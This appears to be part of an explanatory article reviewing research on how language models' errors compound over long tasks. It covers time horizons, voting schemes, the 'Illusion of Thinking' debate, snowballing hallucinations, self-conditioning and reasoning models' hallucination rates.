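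Horizons have nevertheless grown very quickly. METR's original paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early 2026. The uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long and the human completion times for many of those were only guesses. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave new estimates from a test with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these estimates put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, if failure rates were constant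 within tasks, the risk of failure per hour of human work would be falling about tenfold each year.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

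### When errors grow and when they shrink

The p<sup>t</sup> model treats each step as either right or wrong. In some calculations, a step can be slightly off, and later steps can enlarge or reduce the deviation. After ten steps, a deviation is about 58 times as large if each step multiplies it by 1.5, and about a tenth of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.8.

In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on how much worse a model does when it builds on its own steps instead of correct ones. They multiply the size of the error made at each step by an amplification factor, which measures how strongly a small change at that step can affect the final output, both directly and through the steps in between. The limit is the sum of these products plus a term for deviations too large for this approximation,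 and it can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

They fine-tuned three small models to carry out algorithms on graphs, such as finding shortest paths. Over one to six steps, the actual extra error rose with the bound. But the bound was about 8 times the actual error for a Qwen model and 100,000 to a million times for a Llama and a Gemma model, so it can't be used to predict how often the models will fail. Six steps are also too few to show that error grows exponentially over long chains.

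The same paper describes a case in which errors shrink with each step. The researchers trained one-layer transformers to estimate the parameters of simple functions by gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps. Each step moves the estimate towards the right answer from any starting point, so it also reduces errors left by earlier steps. The researchers prove that these transformers become more accurate with more steps. For ordinary language models, they developed a training method that makes each step less sensitive to earlier ones. The method raised accuracy by an average of 3.5% on seven tasks and by 8.2% on longer inputs.

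Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Limited Reasoning Space* that deviations always grow, and derive a maximum useful length for a chain of thought. In their formula, making each step more accurate extends this limit only a little. For example, if deviations grow by about 10% per step and the chain can tolerate 100 times the variance that one step adds, the limit is about 16 steps. Halving the variance added per step, with the same total tolerance, extends the limit only to 19, whereas halving the error rate in the p<sup>t</sup> model doubles the horizon. But the limit depends on the assumption that deviations always grow, and the gradient-descent example shows that they can also shrink. The formula also poorly describes errors such as recalling a wrong name, which is not a small deviation from the right one.

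### Checking each step

Correcting errors lengthens the chains a model can complete much more than a slightly lower error rate does. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps but detects and fixes nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without an uncorrected error rises from 69 to 693.

Voting is another way to correct errors. If a model attempts each step three times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The model can then take about 2,300 steps before its chance of having made no errors falls to 50%. That is more than 30 times as many steps as without voting, for three times the computation per step.

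Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575 moves.

Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, for each attempt at a move. Each call gave the model a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for one move and the resulting position. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

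If a right answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)<sup>k</sup>)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The chance of getting all of a million steps right is 34% with a required lead of three votes and 99% with a lead of four. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only slightly more votes per step than short ones.

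Each vote has to cover a small step. If a single call carried out 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the system would have to sample an enormous number of answers before two correct ones agreed. With small steps, the model also doesn't need a long history. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same approach, in which each call receives only the current state, as a way to stop errors from building up in the context. The drawback is that the model can't detect an earlier wrong move without the history, so each move has to be right before the next one begins.

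Voting fails when attempts tend to make errors on the same steps. Suppose that on 0.1% of steps, some feature of the position causes every attempt to go wrong. Extra votes don't help on these steps, so the 50% horizon stays below 693 steps however many votes the system collects.

When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers but about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, in which the model tended to repeat its reasoning without making progress. MAKER therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers, even when software could have repaired the format. This reduced the number of double errors, although one step still took 18 rounds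 of voting.

When errors are correlated, adding more votes can lower accuracy. Li, Wu and colleagues report that on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as they took a majority vote over more chains of thought. They attribute the fall to noise, but questions of unequal difficulty can also produce it. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where its wrong attempts at a question all give the same answer. One attempt per question scores 65% on average, and a majority vote of three scores 66%. With a very large number of votes, the score falls to 50%, because the model gets all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong.

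MAKER also depends on someone knowing the strategy and how to divide the task into steps. METR describes its typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task is hard to split into a million separate questions.

### Why an intermediate number of steps can be best

A model that reasons in fewer steps has fewer chances to make an error, but it has to do more in each step. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When More Is Less* that this trade-off makes an intermediate length best. In their experiments, accuracy rose as the chain of thought got longer, and then fell. The best length increased with the difficulty of the task and decreased with the capability of the model.

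Suppose a task requires 60 operations, and each written step has a 1% risk of a slip, such as a copying mistake, regardless of how many operations it includes. Each step also has an additional risk equal to the square of its number of operations multiplied by 0.1% for a weaker model or 0.01% for a stronger one.

| Operations per step | Steps | Success, weaker model | Success, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
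| 1 | 60 | 51% | 54% |
| 3 | 20 | 68% | 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 50% | 89% |
| 20 | 3 | 21% | 86% |

Of these options, 20 steps are best for the weaker model and 6 for the stronger one. Splitting the work further adds more risk from the fixed chance of error at each step than it removes by making the steps easier. MAKER succeeded with the smallest possible steps because it discarded the history after each one and voted on the result, which removed nearly all of the fixed risk that makes long chains unreliable in this example.

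Another reason long chains of thought tend to come with wrong answers in ordinary use is that models write more about problems they find hard. Comparing long and short answers therefore can't show that length caused the errors, unless the problems are the same or the researchers control the length.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a widely followed debate about what failures on long tasks mean. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces while keeping the rules the same. A simulator checked every move.

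The first puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. In the second, checker jumping, the player swaps two groups of n coloured pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves according to *LEAD*. In the third, the player stacks blocks in a given order. In the fourth, river crossing, pairs of actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

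On the easiest versions, models did about as well without thinking as with it, or better. Thinking helped at medium difficulty. Beyond some number of pieces, accuracy fell to zero with or without thinking. As the reasoning models approached this point, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general reasoning ability that carries over to harder versions of a problem.

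Part of the collapse occurs because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate if accuracy per step stays constant. A model that solves 90% of six-disk puzzles would then solve 81% with seven disks, 65% with eight and 18% with ten. Meyerson and colleagues summarise the actual results as a high success rate up to five or six disks, then a sharp drop to zero. The drop is steeper than the simple formula predicts, as we would expect if steps become harder in longer tasks.

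*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen published with the model Claude Opus listed as first author, made the best-known objections. The first was that the models reached their output limit or stopped early because of it. Some wrote that the pattern continued and that they would not list every move. Several models did well when asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The second objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, but failing to solve these puzzles still counted as an error.

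Lawsen later described the comment as a joke that contained mistakes. Its second objection is stronger than its first. It is correct and invalidates the results for those versions of the puzzle. But the models were already failing with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the 31 moves for the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, so the number of moves can't be the whole explanation. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make the failures partly an effect of unfamiliarity.

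The objection that models run out of room holds only for the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 82,000 tokens for 13 disks, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit, but only about 10,000 for ten disks and 2,600 for eight. Models that repeat the moves in their chain of thought need more, but a hard limit can't explain most failures at eight disks. A tendency to avoid writing out hundreds of moves might still explain some of them. The short program is weak evidence that a model can carry out the solution, since the standard program appears in many textbooks and a model can reproduce it without working out any moves.

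A follow-up experiment supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked models for the Tower of Hanoi solution in smaller portions, so the whole solution no longer had to fit in one response. The models still failed at around eight disks. When tested only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, however, models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

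Sinha and colleagues propose that the models failed at execution, not reasoning. The models began with many correct moves, so they apparently knew the plan, but they became more likely to make a mistake the longer they had to follow it. MAKER's result supports this for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee's team and Meyerson's both supplied a strategy. The models in Shojaee's study still failed, while a small model in Meyerson's completed a puzzle with 20 disks. The difference must come from MAKER's fresh prompt for each move, its voting and its filtering of answers. The result isn't evidence that the small model could have found the strategy by itself, and it is weak evidence about river crossing, where models failed after only a few moves.

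The lengths at which models' accuracy collapsed in early 2025 were not a fixed limit either. A few months later, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one response in Sinha and colleagues' test of running sums. That is about twice the number of moves in a ten-disk puzzle, although adding a number is easier than choosing a legal move.

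## How an early error causes later ones

In the p<sup>t</sup> model, a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. This assumption is doubtful for language models because they compute each token from all the text before it, including their own earlier output. They learned to do this from documents in which most statements agree with those before them. Once a model has written that a number isn't prime, the most probable continuation is a reason why it isn't, even if the number is prime.

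Some errors just carry forward. If a running total is off by 10 at step 5, it will still be off by 10 at step 50, even if all 45 additions after it are correct. It is harder to tell whether an error also makes new mistakes more likely. Several errors in the same answer are weak evidence that one caused another, because a difficult question can cause many unrelated mistakes. To find out, researchers have to change the earlier text, or give the model a later claim without that text, and check whether the model does better.

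### Defending a wrong first answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether any series of flights from a list of 12 led from one city to another. Every number was prime, and the right answer to every senator and flight question was no. A model that answered wrongly could therefore support its answer only with a false claim, such as one about a number's factors, a senator or a flight.

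GPT-4, for example, wrongly stated that 9677 isn't prime and gave as its reason that 9677 equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9685). When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims in this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The researchers call such claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model makes them to fit an earlier error rather than because it lacks knowledge.

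"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" attributes such errors to models answering before they work through the question. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, although a transformer probably can't test a large number for primality or trace a long route in one pass through its layers. If a model wrongly answers that a number isn't prime, any explanation it gives for that answer must be false. It can avoid this only by retracting the answer, which GPT-4 did in a few cases.

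The 87% figure may be too high. Every claim in the check was false, so a model that tends to answer "no" would reject most of them without knowing anything about the subject. But that tendency can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether Senator John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, as it had claimed, it replied that he had gone to Bowdoin.

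The test also doesn't show how common snowballing is in ordinary use. GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%, while random guessing would give 50%. The models must have tended to give one answer to each kind of question, and in these sets that answer was usually wrong.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their errors. Their error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim. In one chain of thought, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then planned the route around the flight that didn't exist. Writing the steps first delays the answer, but each step becomes part of the context for the next.

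*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations a model has learned between pieces of text and outputs. Repeated wrong answers and false premises both strengthen the association with the false output. If this is right, a user's mistaken question can have the same effect as the model's own mistake.

### A running sum with an edited history

In the snowballing test, the models had to work out the answers themselves. Sinha and colleagues removed nearly all of that difficulty by giving the model all the knowledge it needed and telling it what to do at each step. Their prompt contains a dictionary in which each of 100 five-letter words has a value from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model has to look up its value, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the first word is "alarm", worth 88, and the second is "coach", worth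 −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without thinking first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, meaning that more than half of its runs already contained a mistake. By the horizon formula, a model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up values or only added two numbers, so the errors came from doing both while keeping track of a total.

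The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the drop wasn't just an early error carried into later totals. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, varied the share of wrong totals in them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier totals are correct, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. If accuracy drops further when some of the totals are wrong, the further drop must come from the errors, because the number of turns is the same. They found both effects, and the model got turn 100 wrong more often as they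 put more errors into the history.

Larger models handled long tasks much better. With a correct history, three models of over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors, so size didn't prevent self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals gives the model examples of adding incorrectly, and larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern they find.

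Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Task accuracy depends only on when the first mistake happens, and until then the history contains no mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error on 2% of steps while its history is correct, and on 10% once the history contains an error. Over 100 steps it makes about 6.5 errors on average, compared with 2 if its error rate had stayed at 2%. Its chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is 13% in both cases. Self-conditioning therefore matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, such as a long conversation or work that someone will correct afterwards.

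### Thinking, self-checks and shorter histories

With thinking on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, which may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently.

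The researchers read the chains of thought and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. This makes the result less general than it first appears. In this task, a model can ignore its earlier totals without detecting that they are wrong, because the dictionary and all the user's words are still in the prompt. A model couldn't ignore its earlier answers in a task where later work has to build on them.

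Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not prevent Gemma 3 models from making more mistakes after a history with errors. The researchers used a program to add written reasoning to that history, because otherwise the models stopped reasoning after a few turns despite an instruction to think step by step. The models apparently copied the format of their earlier replies as well as the mistakes in them.

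Telling Gemma 3 to check its previous total in every turn helped at first, but the checks made its replies so long that it ran out of context sooner. The same instruction barely improved the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

Deleting all but the most recent turns was simpler and worked better. Accuracy improved more the fewer turns the researchers kept. Deleting turns also shortens the context, so the gain may not come only from removing errors. The method works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total from its history. MAKER relied on the same property of the Tower of Hanoi.

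Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues used another group's notes on failed runs by AI agents to estimate how often an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These figures probably overstate self-conditioning, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will repeat a mistake whether or not it can see its earlier attempts.

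### How many steps fit in one response

The same researchers also gave models the whole list of words at once and found the longest list they could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach that accuracy on lists of more than six words. With thinking, the results in 2025 were much better but varied widely.

| Model (2025) | Longest list with at least 80% of totals right |
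|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If the models corrected no errors, GPT-5 made a mistake on only about one step in 10,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet on about one in 1,900. But only the final total counted, so the models may have made more mistakes and fixed some of them.

One objection is that a list of numbers can be added in any order, so a network could in principle learn to do much of the work in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices. Theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough to multiply such chains at every length. Without written steps, no model could multiply even two matrices. As with addition, thinking made much longer chains possible.

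### Wrong commitments inside a chain of thought

Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns doesn't help if the error is in the chain of thought that the model is still writing. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in hard mathematics problems. They define a thinking trap as an early wrong commitment that the model fails to undo in its later reasoning. The commitment may be a false assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification, but not a minor arithmetic slip. In one geometry problem, a model assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle, and all its later reasoning depended on this assumption.

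The researchers collected 484 wrong solutions from four reasoning models. They gave a fifth model, GLM-4.7, the correct answers and had it look for the earliest commitment of this kind in each solution. It found one in 89% of the solutions, from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. Two people checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 93% of them.

Every wrong solution contains at least one mistake that the model didn't correct, or the answer would have been right. The 89% figure therefore mostly indicates that these mistakes were more often wrong assumptions and leaps in reasoning than slips in calculation. It doesn't measure how much early mistakes contributed to later ones.

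Restarting the models from different points gives better evidence that an early error causes later ones. Chen and colleagues cut off each chain of thought and had the model continue from there many times. When they cut just before the model's wrong assumption, GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer in 17.5% of the continuations. When they kept the assumption and cut at a later point, where the model had started to question or check its work, it reached the right answer in only 6.7%. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the figures were 13.9% and 9.5%. The models thus did worse with the wrong assumption in the context, even when they had already started to re-examine their work.

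An earlier cut may also leave a model more tokens before it reaches its limit, which could account for part of the difference. More than 80% of the continuations failed even without the trap. Most of these problems were too hard for the models, and the early error was only one reason the models failed.

To use this finding when the answer is unknown, the researchers trained a small model to predict where a trap begins and how likely the reasoning model is to recover from it. If recovery seems unlikely, their system deletes everything from the trap onwards and has the reasoning model try again. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of difficult mathematics and science questions.

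| Model | Wrong solutions with a trap | Accuracy without restarts | Accuracy with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 92% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The restarts helped the three smaller models but slightly hurt the largest, probably because they sometimes discarded good reasoning. They also used about 31% more tokens, so a fairer comparison would have given the ordinary method the same extra computation. Some chains of thought recover from a bad start, and restarting only when recovery seemed unlikely used fewer tokens and gave better results than restarting at every detected trap. On GPT-OSS-20B, for example, selective restarts averaged 73.9% accuracy on four of the five sets, compared with 69.1% for restarts at every trap.

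### Conversations with checked citations

Chatbot users often ask follow-up questions, so an invented fact in one answer becomes part of the context for the next. Fan and colleagues designed HALLUHARD to measure hallucinations in such conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model generates the user's two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, for a total of three turns.

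In the first three fields, the prompt requires a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge extracts claims from the answers, searches the web and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. The hallucination rate in these fields is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, the judge checks for packages and functions that don't exist, and the rate is the share of answers that contain at least one.

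This standard is strict. The judge's instructions for legal cases count a citation with one wrong detail, such as the year, as a failure, along with any claim that the source supports only in part. On a sample of just over 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source was correct and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions.

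The hallucination rate rose over the three turns in all three fields that required citations, but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and compare it to self-conditioning. As evidence, they measured the share of wrong references in the first answer that reappeared in later ones. For the research questions, this share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2.

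### Whether reuse explains the rise

Direct reuse seems too rare to explain much of the increase. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 256 wrong references in its first answers and repeated 10 of them, while GPT-5.2 gave 166 and repeated 34. The judge checked at most 1,000 claims per model from the second and third turns in each field. If each repeated reference made one of those claims a hallucination, reuse would add about 1 percentage point to the later hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 and about 3 points to that of GPT-5.2.

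Even this small contribution is uncertain, because Fan and colleagues don't report how many correct references the model repeated. A good answer to a follow-up question often cites the same works as the first answer. If a model repeats right and wrong references equally often, reuse keeps old errors in the conversation without raising the error rate. A model might also generate the same wrong reference from its weights even without an earlier answer to copy.

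However, the count misses errors that spread less directly. Suppose a model invents a court ruling and the simulated user asks what the ruling means for landlords. The next answer can contain several new falsehoods about landlords without citing the ruling again.

Harder follow-up questions could also produce the rise. The model that plays the user in the legal conversations is told to ask specific questions that build on the discussion. An opening question about when a court will admit a certain kind of testimony can lead to one about how a particular court treated an exception to the rule. Fewer documents cover the second question, so we would expect more errors even if the first answer had contained no errors.

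The programming results fit this explanation quite well. Fan and colleagues observed that the programming conversations start with a broad request to build something and narrow down to fixing one function. A narrower programming request usually needs less unfamiliar code, whereas a narrower legal question needs more obscure facts. The scoring may also contribute, since an answer with fewer function calls has fewer chances to include an invented one. If earlier mistakes make later ones more likely in programming, the effect is too weak to outweigh the benefit of easier requests.

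An experiment like the one with the running sum could separate these causes. Researchers would correct the errors in the first answer, keep the follow-up question the same, and measure whether the second answer improves. They could also ask the follow-up question on its own, reworded so that it makes sense without the conversation. Until someone does this, the cause of the rise will remain unclear.

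Thinking did not reliably stop the models from repeating wrong references in these conversations. GPT-5.2 repeated fewer with thinking (12.5%) than without it (20.5%), but GPT-5 repeated more (9.4% compared with 5.4%). The counts are small, between 16 and 34 references per model. Still, the contrast with the running sum makes sense, because a model can't ignore its previous answer when the user is asking about it.

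### What search and longer reasoning change

Searching the web can correct an error that the model would otherwise build on, and it had a larger effect than thinking did. The table shows hallucination rates averaged over all three turns. The last column averages percentages of claims together with percentages of answers, so it is useful only for ranking models.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
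|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

The effect of search depended on the field. It cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate on medical guidelines by about two-thirds, but didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal cases and slightly raised Claude's error rate in programming. These models date from late 2025, and the questions deliberately ask for detailed, rarely documented information, so the error rates are much higher than a typical user would see.

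Search prevented invented sources much better than it prevented false descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference from 28% to 6%. The share with content the source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model may therefore find the right paper, read only a summary and guess the rest. Claude's share of unsupported claims fell further, from 84% to 30%, perhaps because it cited encyclopedic pages more often.

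More reasoning did not steadily reduce errors. On the legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Across the four fields, DeepSeek's reasoning model had a rate of 76.8%, compared with 75.8% for its ordinary model.

This is partly because models wrote more detailed answers when they reasoned longer. Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, and the judge checked 1,184 and 1,454 claims respectively. Its hallucination rate fell by 1.4 percentage points, but the number of false or unsupported claims among those checked rose from about 547 to about 651. In a conversation, all of these claims go into the context for the next answer.

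## Whether training models to reason makes them hallucinate more

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that gave false answers about people far more often than o1, an earlier reasoning model. This raised the question of whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more, and the first studies had conflicting results. Later evidence suggests that the effect depends on what the model is asked and on the rest of its training, especially whether it has learned to decline to answer.

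PersonQA, an OpenAI test, asks for publicly available facts about people. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the models' safety tests, gives the share of questions each model answered correctly and its hallucination rate. OpenAI's August 2025 report on its open gpt-oss models defines that rate as the share answered incorrectly. The two shares don't add up to 100%, presumably because the models declined to answer the remaining questions.

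| Model on PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| o4-mini, August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 49% | 21% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 53% | 31% | 77% |

OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall than o1, so it makes both more accurate claims and more false ones. The table supports this. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o1 scores higher, by 31 to 26. Without the penalty for wrong answers, o3 scores higher, by 59 to 47.

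The answers o3 gave were also less reliable, with 36% wrong, compared with 25% of o1's. This could be only because o1 declined harder questions that o3 answered. Without results for individual questions, we can't tell whether o3 also did worse on the questions o1 answered. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's higher hallucination rate to its smaller size, since small models know less about the world, but says the difference between o1 and o3 needs more research.

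All three are reasoning models, so their PersonQA results can't show what happens when a developer trains an ordinary model to reason. The rates can also change over time. Between April and August, o4-mini's rate fell by 12 points while its accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, though it warns in its system cards that results for a model already in use may come from a newer version.

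### OpenAI's later models

PersonQA results can't be tracked much further, because the test is missing from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in the same month as the gpt-oss report, and from the baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The GPT-5 card does include results without web access on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. The last column is again the remainder.

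| Model on SimpleQA | Reasons first? | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On these questions, o3 was wrong less often than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. The most informative comparison is between two small models that both reason before answering, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI presents as its successor. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, and its accuracy was only 2 points lower. If it had declined half the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 12%, so it must have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong. A model can therefore be trained to reason and still decline when it is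 likely to be wrong.

In longer answers, o3 made false claims much more often than GPT-4o. OpenAI asked models for biographies and for detailed descriptions of people and places, again without web access, and used a grader based on o3, with web access, to check the claims. According to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, 7.9% of o3's claims in the descriptions were false, compared with 1.4% for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1% for GPT-4o. In the biographies, the rates were 24.2% for o3, 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.6% for GPT-4o.

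The gap between o3 and GPT-4o disappeared when the models could search. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's. o3 also made slightly more correct claims per response than GPT-4o (7.7 compared with 6.8), as we would expect from a model that makes more claims overall. These models differ in much more than whether they reason, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. They do show that not every reasoning model had error rates as high as o3's.

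Without a search engine, GPT-5 got 39% of scholarly citations wrong, half as many as GPT-4o did, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*.

### Comparing reasoning models with the models they came from

A more direct test compares a reasoning model with the model its developers started from. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 12 reasoning models, using SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. It groups the models by how developers trained them. The first group learned from examples of long chains of thought and then went through RL on problems with checkable answers. The second went straight to RL, and the third learned only from examples, usually written by a stronger model. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy before and after this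 training.

| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning, then RL | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
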